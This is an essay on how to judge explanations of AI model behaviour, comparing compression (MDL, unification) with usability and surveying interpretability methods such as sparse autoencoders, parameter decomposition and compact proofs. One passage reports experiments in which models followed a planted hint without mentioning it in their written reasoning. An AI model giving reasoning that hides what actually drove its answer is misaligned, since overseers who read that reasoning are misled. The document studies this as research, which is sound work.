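# Compression and usability as standards for explaining AI model behaviour

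## What it means to explain a model's behaviour, and two ways to judge the result

Explaining an AI model's behaviour means saying why the model produces the outputs it does. This is hard because nobody programs the behaviour directly. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a neural network, which is a very long calculation with billions of numerical settings (the weights) learned from data. Engineers can read every weight and repeat every calculation exactly, and still not know why the model refused one request and granted a similar one. Interpretability is the research field that tries to explain such behaviour, and its branch mechanistic interpretability looks for the causes inside the network.

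Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation good. Some judge it by how much behaviour it covers relative to the length of its description, others by whether anyone can use it to predict, debug or audit a model. The choice of standard matters because researchers sometimes produce rival explanations of the same model, and without criteria for choosing between them, a reader can only suspend judgement or go by taste. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that analysed the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but proposed mechanisms that contradict each other.

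### What gets explained, and in what terms

When a chatbot sometimes refuses requests, someone may want to explain a single output (why did it refuse this question about cleaning products?), a pattern of outputs (why does it refuse medical questions that mention a dose?) or a trait (why is it so cautious?).

Explanations of a model's behaviour use different vocabularies. One describes internal components. For example, some quantity inside the network rises when a prompt mentions poison, and later stages of the calculation turn it into a refusal. Another describes training. Influence functions, for example, estimate which training examples helped or harmed a model, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2017 that used them to find mislabelled examples. A third describes character, as when people say that a model is cautious or eager to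 please, as they would of a colleague. Explanations of this kind are the quickest to state, but they don't name the cause, and "it refuses because it is cautious" may only describe the refusals again.

Researchers who look inside a model, or at what it writes, rely on a handful of basic methods.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

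A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each item, called a feature, stands for one concept.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. Researchers find a circuit by disabling or swapping parts of the network and checking whether the behaviour changes.

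Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. If adding a supposed "refusal" direction makes the model turn down harmless requests, that is causal evidence that the direction is involved in refusing.

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and reading it takes no special tools. But the text may not describe the process that produced the answer.

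Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a developer could train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, and it would produce convincing reasons for a model's decisions with no guarantee that they had any connection to those decisions.

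Written reasoning can fail in the same way. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers planted a hint in the prompt, and models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. It also reports that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for faithful reasoning. The written reasoning must determine the answer, it must capture everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and the model must actually use it. Without the third condition, a rationalisation of an answer the model had already reached would pass.

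Faithfulness also has a weaker and a stronger form. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful when it gives the same outputs as the model. The stronger form, explanatory faithfulness, requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's as well. For example, a pocket calculator and a child with pencil and paper get the same product for 17 × 24, but a description of the child's long multiplication would not correctly explain how the calculator works.

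### The compression standard, with a worked example

The most exact form of judging explanations by their length in bits is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed in statistics from 1978 on. (A related tradition in philosophy holds that to explain is to unify many facts under few principles.) Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts from the observation that any regularity in data can be used to describe the data in fewer symbols. One line of computer code can produce a string of 10,000 binary digits that just repeats 0001, but a record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

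To compare explanations, one adds up two lengths:

L(E) + L(data given E)

L(E) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation E. L(data given E) is the number of bits needed to recover the actual data from E, which for a rule about outcomes means listing the rule's errors. The two-part code adds these lengths, and the best explanation has the smallest sum. A short rule with many exceptions makes the error term large, while an account detailed enough to avoid all errors makes L(E) large. Quinlan and Rivest (1989) applied the principle to classification rules in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, and *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) used it to describe where a classifier goes wrong.

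The code can be thought of as a message. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which Alice and Bob both have the inputs, and Alice only has to send the outcomes. For example, they might both have the same 1,000 prompts, and Alice knows which ones a model accepted and which it refused. A plain list of these outcomes takes 1,000 bits, one per prompt.

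Alice can do better with a rule and a list of the prompts it gets wrong. Suppose she and Bob share a catalogue of 1,024 conditions that a prompt might meet ("mentions a weapon", "asks for a dose", "is in French"), so naming one takes 10 bits. They have also agreed on how each type of rule combines its conditions. Under Rule A, the model refuses if any of four conditions holds, and naming them takes 40 bits. Under Rule B, the model refuses if any of eight triggers holds, unless that trigger's exception also holds. Naming the eight triggers and eight exceptions takes 160 bits. Rule A gets 20 of the 1,000 prompts wrong, and Rule B gets 2 wrong.

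Now Alice has to correct the errors. Stating how many there are takes about 10 bits, since the number could be anything from 0 to 1,000. Then she has to say which prompts they occur on. There are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 prompts out of 1,000, so specifying the right set takes about 138 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number. The same formula, which *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* gives for picking d items out of m, yields about 19 bits for Rule B's two errors.

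| Bits needed | Plain list | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the rule | none | 40 | 160 |
| Stating the number of errors | none | 10 | 10 |
| Naming the errors | none | 138 | 19 |
| Total for 1,000 prompts | 1,000 | 188 | 189 |

Both rules shrink the message by more than four fifths, and the resulting lengths differ by only one bit. The compression standard therefore rates them about equally, but which one is more useful depends on the task. A help-desk worker can remember Rule A's four conditions and apply them at a glance, though the rule is wrong about one prompt in fifty. Rule B is wrong about only one prompt in five hundred, but applying it means checking up to sixteen conditions. Nobody will do that during a phone call, but a script that sorts incoming requests can do it easily.

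The tie also depends on the number of prompts. With 10,000 prompts and the same error rates, Rule A's total comes to about 1,462 bits and Rule B's to about 378, because the bits needed to state a rule stay fixed while the bits needed to correct its errors grow. With 100 prompts, Rule B takes more bits than the plain list, so by this standard it explains nothing. Grünwald's tutorial describes the general pattern that the principle may come to favour more complex accounts as data accumulate.

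The catalogue matters just as much. If Alice and Bob shared only 32 conditions, at 5 bits each, Rule B would win with 109 bits to Rule A's 168. With about a million conditions, at 20 bits each, Rule A would win with 228 bits to Rule B's 349. Grünwald identifies this as the main weakness of the two-part code, because a hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. Later versions of MDL remove this arbitrariness for many families of statistical models. An explanation in ordinary English does not belong to such a family, so someone still has to choose the catalogue.

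A good score also doesn't show that an explanation matches the network's mechanism. The data in this example are acceptances and refusals, so the code rewards only behavioural faithfulness, and the network might reach its refusals without checking any of the sixteen conditions. For the code to reward a match with the mechanism, the data must also include internal activations.

### The usability standard

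An explanation is usable if it helps a specified person do a specified task better than they could without it. Orgad and colleagues, who argue for judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible, list what different audiences need. Developers want to know which data points to keep or which behaviour to change. An engineer who runs an application wants the cause of a particular failure, a clinician wants reasons in terms of clinical features, and an auditor wants a summary of the whole system. A finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact" may be true and still not help a radiologist decide whether to trust a diagnosis.

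People want different things from explanations in ordinary life too. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) draws on social science to list these purposes: improving one's own understanding of how something works, checking whether the explainer understands it, correcting someone else's understanding, assigning blame, and justifying or persuading. The last purpose shows why we have to say who an explanation is usable for. An explanation that persuades customers is usable for the vendor, but it may leave the customers worse off if they now trust outputs they should have checked.

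A usable explanation need not be faithful to the model. Orgad and colleagues also note that an explanation may reflect the model accurately and still be more than its readers can use. They treat faithfulness as a separate test from usability.

### Short, general and easy to grasp

Much of the argument between the two standards runs together three properties that an explanation can have or lack independently.

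A short explanation takes few bits to state, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation posits, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures may rank the same explanations differently.

A general explanation holds for cases beyond those used to find it. Suppose every refused prompt in the sample of 1,000 happened to be longer than 200 words, and every accepted one shorter. "It refuses long prompts" would be very short and fit the whole sample, but it could fail on a new long prompt, such as a recipe. The complete list of weights covers every output the network will ever produce, but it is enormous.

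Some evidence suggests that shorter descriptions generalise better. Yang and colleagues estimated how many extra bits a network's training adds to the message needed to send the labels, and compared this with the gap between the network's error on its training images and on new ones. The correlation was 0.9 or higher on two standard image-recognition datasets. But this result is about networks and the images they learn from, so it does not automatically apply to a person's explanation of a network, which is usually fitted to far fewer cases.

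An explanation is easy to grasp if its reader can take it in and reason with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who favour compression, use the zip file to show that a short explanation isn't always easy to grasp. The compressed file holds the same content in fewer bits, but it is not obvious that anyone understands more for having it. Adding three worked examples to a rule makes the message longer but often makes the rule easier to follow. Ease also depends on the concepts a reader already has. A defender of compression could reply that an easy explanation is one that is short in the reader's own vocabulary, with the reader's mind in the role of Alice and Bob's catalogue. That may well be right, but description length would then differ from reader to reader, and nobody knows how to measure it for most of them.

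### Where the two sides part

The two camps overlap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count practical utility as one mark of a good explanation, and Orgad and colleagues allow for exploratory work with no immediate use.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the conjecture that networks contain compact structure humans can understand, at least where the networks generalise. They hold that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founding figures, no longer sees a path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast.

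People disagree about when an explanation should have to prove useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for work that it can test on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. A commenter on the team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

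The camps are not neatly divided over whether a given model has one best explanation or a different one for each person and purpose, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that the ideal explanation depends on what its reader knows and wants to do.

Another dispute is whether an explanation that compresses well also helps people when they try to use it. Experiments can test this fairly directly, unlike the other disputes.

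## The case for compression and unification

The idea that explaining means accounting for more with less comes from the philosophy of science, where its defenders took their examples from physics, genetics and logic. Interpretability researchers who favour compression draw on this tradition, and the best-known objections to it also apply to their work.

### Fewer facts to accept without explanation

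Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked why scientific explanations produce understanding. He said a theory of explanation should cover most of the theories that everyone regards as explanatory, should not depend on the tastes of particular scientists or periods, and should show how explaining something leads to understanding it.

He thought the theories of his day each failed at least one of these demands. Carl Hempel held that we explain something by deducing it from laws, which shows that it was to be expected. But a falling barometer gives us good reason to expect a storm without helping us understand why storms happen. Others held that explanations relate unfamiliar things to familiar ones, but physics often explains the familiar by the unfamiliar, such as ordinary reflections by the behaviour of electromagnetic waves. A third group held that each period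 has its own idea of what needs no explaining, which makes explanation partly a matter of fashion.

Friedman's own answer starts from the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. Physicists can apply the laws of mechanics to these molecules to derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If that were all, Friedman argues, they would only have replaced one brute fact (a fact accepted without explanation) with another. But the same laws also yield Graham's law, on how fast gases diffuse, and the amount of heat needed to warm a gas by a degree. So physicists now have one brute fact instead of three. They can also derive the orbits of the planets and the fall of objects near the earth from the laws of mechanics, which reduces the number of brute facts further.

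This lets Friedman answer the old complaint that science explains nothing because it only replaces one puzzle with another. He agrees that the basic laws remain unexplained and says they can be as strange as quantum mechanics, but he argues that we understand more because there are fewer of them.

Counting facts is difficult because someone could join four laws with the word "and" and claim to have reduced four facts to one. Friedman replies that the joined sentence still counts as four, because people could have grounds to accept each part separately. By the same test, the sentence "This chatbot refuses questions about doses, refuses questions about locks and adds warnings to recipes" states three facts. Researchers would reduce them to one if they found a single internal mechanism that produced all three behaviours. Friedman admits that he has little to say about what makes two claims separately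 acceptable, though his whole method of counting depends on it.

### Fewer patterns of argument

Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989) develops a theory he first published in 1981. He shares Friedman's aim but counts patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern consists of an argument with blanks in it, directions for filling the blanks, and a note of which lines are premises and which follow from others.

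His example from early genetics has six lines. The first three give a gene with two variants, one of them dominant, the traits that go with each combination of variants, and the combination each individual in a family tree has. In the fourth, a parent passes on each of its two variants with probability one half. From these, a geneticist works out the expected combinations in the offspring (line five) and then the expected traits (line six). The same six lines work for any trait controlled by one such gene, in any species. Later geneticists extended the pattern to cases with more genes and more variants.

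Kitcher holds that the best set of explanations yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that arguments can't easily fit them. Otherwise, a pattern that fits any argument would unify everything. Critics doubt that Kitcher excluded every trivial pattern. He doesn't say how to weigh the number of conclusions, the number of patterns and their stringency against each other, and he accepts that there may sometimes be no single best set.

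Kitcher's best argument against merely listing causes concerns the ratio of boys to girls at birth. Suppose a city's hospitals record very nearly 1.04 boys for every girl over a century. Every birth has a complete causal history involving sperm, eggs and a pregnancy, but nobody who asks about the ratio wants those details. The explanation is that natural selection favours equal numbers at the age of reproduction, and more boys than girls die before then. Similarly, the full list of multiplications behind a neural network's answer is the answer's complete causal history, but it leaves out the pattern that the answer shares with other answers.

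### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Wilkenfeld goes further and says that understanding consists in compressing information into a form the mind can use. He begins with a fellow student who memorised an entire proof about a system of logic for an exam. Forgetting even one trivial step would have left the student lost. A trained logician has probably not memorised the proof, but can rebuild it from a few rules and a general idea of how such proofs go.

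The first premise is that having all the information is not enough for understanding. The second is that the student lacks the ability to produce the information from something smaller, and the third is that this ability comes in degrees. Wilkenfeld says it would be odd to give someone who can derive one new consequence of a theory the same credit as someone who can construct whole new proofs. It therefore matters how much a person can produce from how much they store. A further argument is that the mind has limited room, so whatever we have in our heads when we understand something very complicated has to be simpler than the thing itself.

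He concludes that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. He measures the description with the two-part code.

The account also covers ordinary cases. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows that he was late because a meeting ran long. His wife, who has sat through such meetings, can work out from the same fact what probably went on and how he felt, so she understands his lateness better. Short descriptions also leave out noise. Someone who remembers a scatter of measurements as "a simple curve plus some error" will usually predict the next measurement better than someone who remembers a complicated curve through every point.

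Wilkenfeld acknowledges that he relies mostly on his own intuitions about cases. His definition mentions usefulness, which depends on context, so it includes part of the rival standard, usability.

### Precision, power and unification

None of these theories comes with a worked-out score for unification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi provide one for explanations of neural networks, using measures from Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, a proposal about why people prefer some explanations to others. Here an explanation E is anything that assigns probabilities to possible observations x₁, x₂, … xₙ. The measures are:

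precision = average of log₂ P(x₁, x₂, … xₙ given E)

power = average of [log₂ P(x₁ given E) + … + log₂ P(xₙ given E)]

unification = precision − power

Precision measures how definite an explanation's predictions are about the observations taken together, and power measures the same for the observations taken one at a time. The difference between them is what the explanation adds by connecting the observations. Both scores use logarithms of probabilities, which are zero or negative, so scores closer to zero mean more definite predictions. Without its minus sign, precision is the average number of bits Alice would need to send Bob the data if they had agreed on the explanation E beforehand.

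Suppose someone asks a model ten yes-or-no questions. According to one account, the answers will be all honest or all dishonest, each with probability one half. Each pattern has a probability of one half, so precision is −1 bit. Taken alone, each answer also has a probability of one half of being honest, which gives −1 bit per answer and a power of −10 bits. Unification is the difference, −1 − (−10) = 9 bits. The account doesn't help us predict the first answer, but once we have seen that answer, we can predict the other nine.

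| Account of the ten answers | Precision | Power | Unification |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest or all dishonest, each with probability one half | −1 | −10 | 9 |
| Each answer honest or dishonest by a separate coin toss | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| All honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each average weights possible data by the probability the account assigns to them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo include this weighting in their formula, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi state it only in the accompanying text. If the average weighted all 1,024 patterns equally, the first account would have a precision of minus infinity, because it assigns zero probability to 1,022 of them.

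The last row shows that the account that compresses best is not always the most unifying. If everyone agrees that all ten answers will be honest, Alice has nothing to send. But unification is zero because the answers can't vary, so seeing one gives no new information about the rest.

All three scores describe what an account predicts before anyone checks it. Suppose all ten answers then turn out to be honest. The probability of this result was 1/2 under the first account and 1/1,024 under the coin-toss account. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, someone who had thought the two accounts equally likely should now favour the first by 512 to 1. A single dishonest answer among nine honest ones would have refuted the first account. Wojtowicz and DeDeo add that unifying theories are easier to test, because one can check combinations of observations, such as the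 45 pairs that ten answers make, as well as single ones.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat unification as a sign of truth as well as a convenience. The main reason to do so is that a unifying account includes a claim about how observations go together. That claim could be false, so the account gains a lot of support if the observations fit it.

### The direction of causes

The height of a tower explains the length of its shadow, but not the other way around, even though we can calculate either from the other given the sun's position and the laws of optics. Anyone who judges explanations only by what we can derive from them has to account for why only one of these derivations is an explanation.

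Kitcher answers that the shadow derivation belongs to a less unified system. We usually explain the size of things by how they came into being and what happened to them afterwards, and this pattern works for towers, stars and embryos. We can derive sizes from shadows only for things that cast them. Extending the shadow pattern to the shadows that things would cast if someone lit, coated or unrolled them would bundle many different properties together under one name. Kitcher even holds that our idea of causation comes from this ordering of explanations.

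Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, replies with a pattern that derives an object's earlier states from its final state and the changes it went through. The known fundamental laws work equally well in both directions of time, so with full information this pattern yields as many conclusions as Kitcher's. We then cannot use unification to decide which of the two explains. Gijsbers assumes full information, but argues that Kitcher must assume it too, since we may know the length of a flagpole's shadow without knowing the flagpole's history.

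Gijsbers also imagines a list of a town's residents in which every Rotary club member is bald. The rule "all Rotary members are bald" unifies many entries on the list because we can derive them from it, but joining the Rotary club didn't make anyone bald.

Defenders of unification can reply by giving up Kitcher's larger ambition. Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert, whose theory Gijsbers also examines, take causal knowledge as given and add a bonus for arguments that run from cause to effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly hold that a mechanistic explanation of a neural network is valid only if it identifies a step-by-step causal chain. The other virtues then help to choose between explanations that pass this test.

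I think Gijsbers' objection succeeds against the claim that explanation is only unification. It is a much weaker objection to using compression as one standard among several, especially for neural networks, where researchers can intervene on the parts. Suppose a direction in a model's activations is active whenever the model refuses a request. Describing this pattern takes the same number of bits whether the direction causes the refusals or merely accompanies them, but steering can help settle which is true.

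### Whether the choice of language decides the winner

The length of a description depends on the language used, as the catalogue of conditions did for Alice and Bob. Kitcher meets the same problem with a magician who "hexes" table salt by waving his hands over it. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so we can derive that a hexed sample will dissolve, but the hexing doesn't explain why. Kitcher points out that chemistry covers hexed and unhexed salt with one pattern of derivation. An opponent could do the same by inventing a single word for "either hexed, or unhexed and made of sodium chloride". Kitcher forbids such artificial words, but he admits that a shared language determines which words count as artificial. Scientists sometimes have good reason to change their language, and he gives only partial conditions for when they may.

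Wilkenfeld replies that the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. Changing the language alters only the bits needed to state a rule. With 1,000 prompts, changing the catalogue reversed the ranking of Rule A and Rule B. With 10,000 prompts and the same error rates, Rule B needs 298 bits in total and Rule A needs 1,442 if naming a condition takes 5 bits, and the totals are 538 and 1,502 if it takes 20. Even if the catalogue allowed Rule A to be stated in zero bits, correcting its errors would still take about 1,422 bits.

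This reply is good when there is plenty of data and everyone agrees on the language before looking at it. It is weaker when an explanation is based on a few dozen outputs, or when its author coined a term after seeing the results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define description length relative to a background theory, which makes the dependence on language explicit but doesn't remove it.

Another weakness of unification scores is that they depend on how we divide up the observations. For the account on which the ten answers are all honest or all dishonest, we could record the second to tenth answers as "same as the first" or "different from the first". The record contains the same information, and precision is still −1 bit. But the account now predicts "same" with certainty nine times, so power rises from −10 bits to −1 and unification falls from 9 bits to 0. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that such shifts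 can happen, and say that people judge explanations against a background set of variables that is usually stable. For neural networks there is often no such agreed set, so precision is the safer number to compare.

### Short descriptions that nobody can grasp

Logicians can build all the usual connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not", from a single one, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". "Not A" becomes "not both A and A", and "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)". A system with this one connective is more unified than the usual systems but much harder to understand. Wilkenfeld takes the example from Paul Humphreys, who used it against unification theories.

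Wilkenfeld answers that understanding depends on what a person can store and unpack. Most people could only learn the Sheffer system by rote, so it compresses nothing for them. He also holds that a scientist whose computer has just frozen still understands her theory, while someone who only knows which button starts the program understands very little. Similarly, anyone with the right hardware can use a language model's weights to reproduce its outputs, but the machine does all the unpacking.

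The answer works, but it makes description length depend on the reader, so we can no longer tell which explanation is better just by counting bits on paper. Wojtowicz and DeDeo likewise say that an explanation must be intelligible before we can ask about its value, and they leave intelligibility to further work.

### When people overvalue unification

Simon DeDeo has warned that a taste for unifying explanations can mislead people. "Conspiracy theories are in many ways great explanations," he says in the Santa Fe Institute's *What makes an explanation good enough?* (2021). The article's example is Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Police arrested him soon afterwards for driving without a licence plate, with a loaded gun in the car. Some people could not believe that a criminal mastermind would be so careless, and found it easier to think he was a scapegoat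 for a conspiracy of the powerful.

A conspiracy theory explains odd details that the official account leaves as accidents, and connects them through a few hidden plotters. Its believers have to keep adding to it to explain the contrary evidence and the cover-up, so it is less simple than it first looks. They notice how few bits the data take once they accept the theory, but ignore how many bits it takes to state the theory, which is the other part of the two-part code. Full description length counts both, so DeDeo's warning is about people who use only half of the standard. He doesn't think unification is bad in itself, and gives Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism as a case where it worked.

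The evidence that people generally overvalue unification is mixed. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment in which leading people to see illusory patterns in things like stock returns also made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. But they also cite one in which people were asked why a woman painted her nails in the shower. Participants tended to prefer the explanation that she was afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug over the explanation that she was obsessive-compulsive, though the second would connect this behaviour with many others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability research pays too little attention to both unification and simplicity.

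## Interpretability methods that aim for short descriptions

No computer can search every possible explanation of a network for the shortest one, so researchers who favour compression have to measure something simpler. Some count the bits needed to record a network's activations, and some count how many pieces of the weights each input requires. Others measure the length of a proof about the network's accuracy, or train the network itself to have few connections.

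### Counting bits in a sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct a network's activations accurately while using as few features from its dictionary at a time as possible. The second goal, sparsity, is a proxy for interpretability, which is hard to measure automatically during training.

Sparsity alone favours ever larger dictionaries. A dictionary with a separate entry for every set of activations in the data would be as sparse as possible, because each set would need only one feature, but it would just be a copy of the data. A milder form of this problem, called feature splitting, occurs in practice. One dictionary had dozens of features for the letter "P", each for a different context.

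Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing SAEs by description length instead. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a network's activations, and both have the dictionary. For each token (a word or piece of a word), she has to say which features are active and how strongly. This takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits used to record the strength of each one, and D is the size of the dictionary, so naming a feature takes log₂ D bits. A larger dictionary usually lowers L₀, but naming each feature then takes more bits.

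The formula gives these results for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with 7 bits for each strength:

| What Alice sends | Numbers per token | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SAE's features | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| One entry for each possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, but that figure comes from multiplying B by log₂ D, whereas their formula adds them. With addition, the SAE still has the shortest message, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favours the SAE, as they acknowledge, because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two messages lose nothing.

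The better argument against the giant dictionary is its length. Alice has to send Bob the dictionary once, and the table leaves this out because a fixed number of bits hardly matters when there is enough data. The SAE's dictionary contains about 19 million numbers. At 8 bits each, Alice would need to send about 39,000 tokens before the bits she saved over sending raw activations made up for the dictionary. The giant dictionary's number of entries has 602 digits, so no amount of data could make up for sending it.

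Counting bits also gives a rule for when to split a feature. Suppose one feature means "in French" and another means "about cooking", and each is active on 10% of tokens. An SAE could replace them with three features: French cooking, French without cooking, and cooking in other languages. This always lowers the average number of active features, so it always improves sparsity. But if the two topics are unrelated and overlap on only 1% of tokens, the two original features take 0.94 bits per token and the three new ones take 0.95, so the split isn't worth making. If they overlap on 9% of tokens, the three features take only 0.60 bits, so the split is worth making.

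A test of the method compared SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs had features that looked like whole digits copied from the data, and the least sparse had features that looked like small fragments and dots. The SAE with the shortest description was between these in sparsity, and its features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several different digits.

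Besides a short code, they require that a reader can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, and nobody could learn what each pair does.

The team trained SAEs this way on nothing larger than the digits. They calculated the GPT-2 figures using an SAE that someone else had trained. Their evidence that the strokes are more interpretable is that they look more meaningful, which doesn't show whether SAE features help people with practical tasks.

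### Splitting the weights into pieces

A short description of a network's activations may not explain how the network computes one set of activations from another. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to describe the weights instead. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

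Parameter decomposition methods look for components that add up to the network's original weights, with as few as possible in use on any one input and each as simple as possible. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Ideally, one component would contain that fact and nothing else. Removing it would change the network's answer to a question about the sky's colour, but not its answer to a question about grammar.

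Attribution-based parameter decomposition starts with a set of candidate components. For each input, it estimates how much each component contributes to the output, runs the network with only the top few, and adjusts these to bring the result closer to the original output. Training also penalises components that fail to add up to the original weights, or that involve more layers and more independent patterns than they need. In tests on three toy networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

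The method needs too much memory for real language models because every component takes as much memory as the whole network. It also works only if someone guesses roughly how many components each input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) dealt with both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split each table of weights into pieces made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For a 768 by 768 table, each piece takes 1,536 numbers to store instead of 589,824. A small added network predicts which pieces an input doesn't need. Training then weakens those pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. This version handled slightly larger toy networks.

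Random checks can miss the combinations that do the most damage, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a search for the worst combination. They explain the need for such strict tests by describing a way to cheat. Someone could make up a separate component for every input, chosen to produce the right output for that input alone, and then add one last component to make the total come out right. Each input would then need only one component, but the decomposition would just be a table of inputs and outputs, which could be built without looking inside the network.

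The cheat works if all the unneeded components are switched off together, but fails if the output must also stay the same with any mixture of them switched on, because components made for other inputs would then interfere.

The team applied the new method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They left out the table that turns words into numbers and back, so the decomposition covers about 28 million weights. It has roughly 10,000 pieces in use, and an average token needs 205 of them. Many have a recognisable role. One piece is active on the word "it", and another on words such as "there" and "it" that often come before "is". Editing a single piece by hand changed how the model predicts emoticons.

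They also found little sign of feature splitting. When they varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They compared this with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, where the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

The decomposition loses a good deal of the model's ability. With only the pieces marked as needed, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. A longer search still finds harmful combinations. On a standard measure where zero means identical, the predictions of the altered and original models differed by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 40 after 320.

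Bushnaq and colleagues don't think an explanation should withstand every possible attack, because an attacker can exploit tiny random effects in parts of the network that hardly matter. They don't know how much resistance is enough, and suggest looking at which pieces people might want to remove, and on which inputs. Although their method is built on description length, they decide how accurate the explanation has to be based on its practical use.

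They also admit that the length of the list of weights an input uses, which they minimise, is a stand-in for the length of a description of what those weights compute. They have no general way to measure the length of that description. The list itself isn't very short either. By the formula used earlier for Rule A's errors, specifying which 205 of 10,000 pieces a token needs takes more than 1,400 bits, though a code that took account of which pieces tend to occur together could use fewer. The model is also tiny by current standards. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 2,600 times as many weights.

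### Turning an explanation into a proof

Someone who understands why long multiplication works knows that it gives the right answers without trying every pair of numbers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to neural networks. It turns an explanation of a network into a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. A good explanation should make this program fast and the guaranteed minimum close to the true accuracy.

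It is easy to make an accuracy guarantee either tight or quick to compute if the other doesn't matter. Testing every input gives the model's exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but takes the longest. A guarantee of at least 0% accuracy takes no work but is useless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the approach because researchers can use it to grade a mechanistic explanation however they arrived at it.

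Gross's team trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single layer and about 8,300 weights. Their behaviour has a simple explanation: the network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

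There are nearly 17 million possible inputs. The explanation allows a proof to check only those with at most three different numbers, and to use the worst results among them as a limit for the rest. Other proofs use more of the explanation to save more work. Some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks, were:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
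| Try every input | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next makes it another 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Across 102 kinds of proof, the shorter ones tended to depend on more understanding of the network, and the guarantees were tighter when the explanation matched the network more closely.

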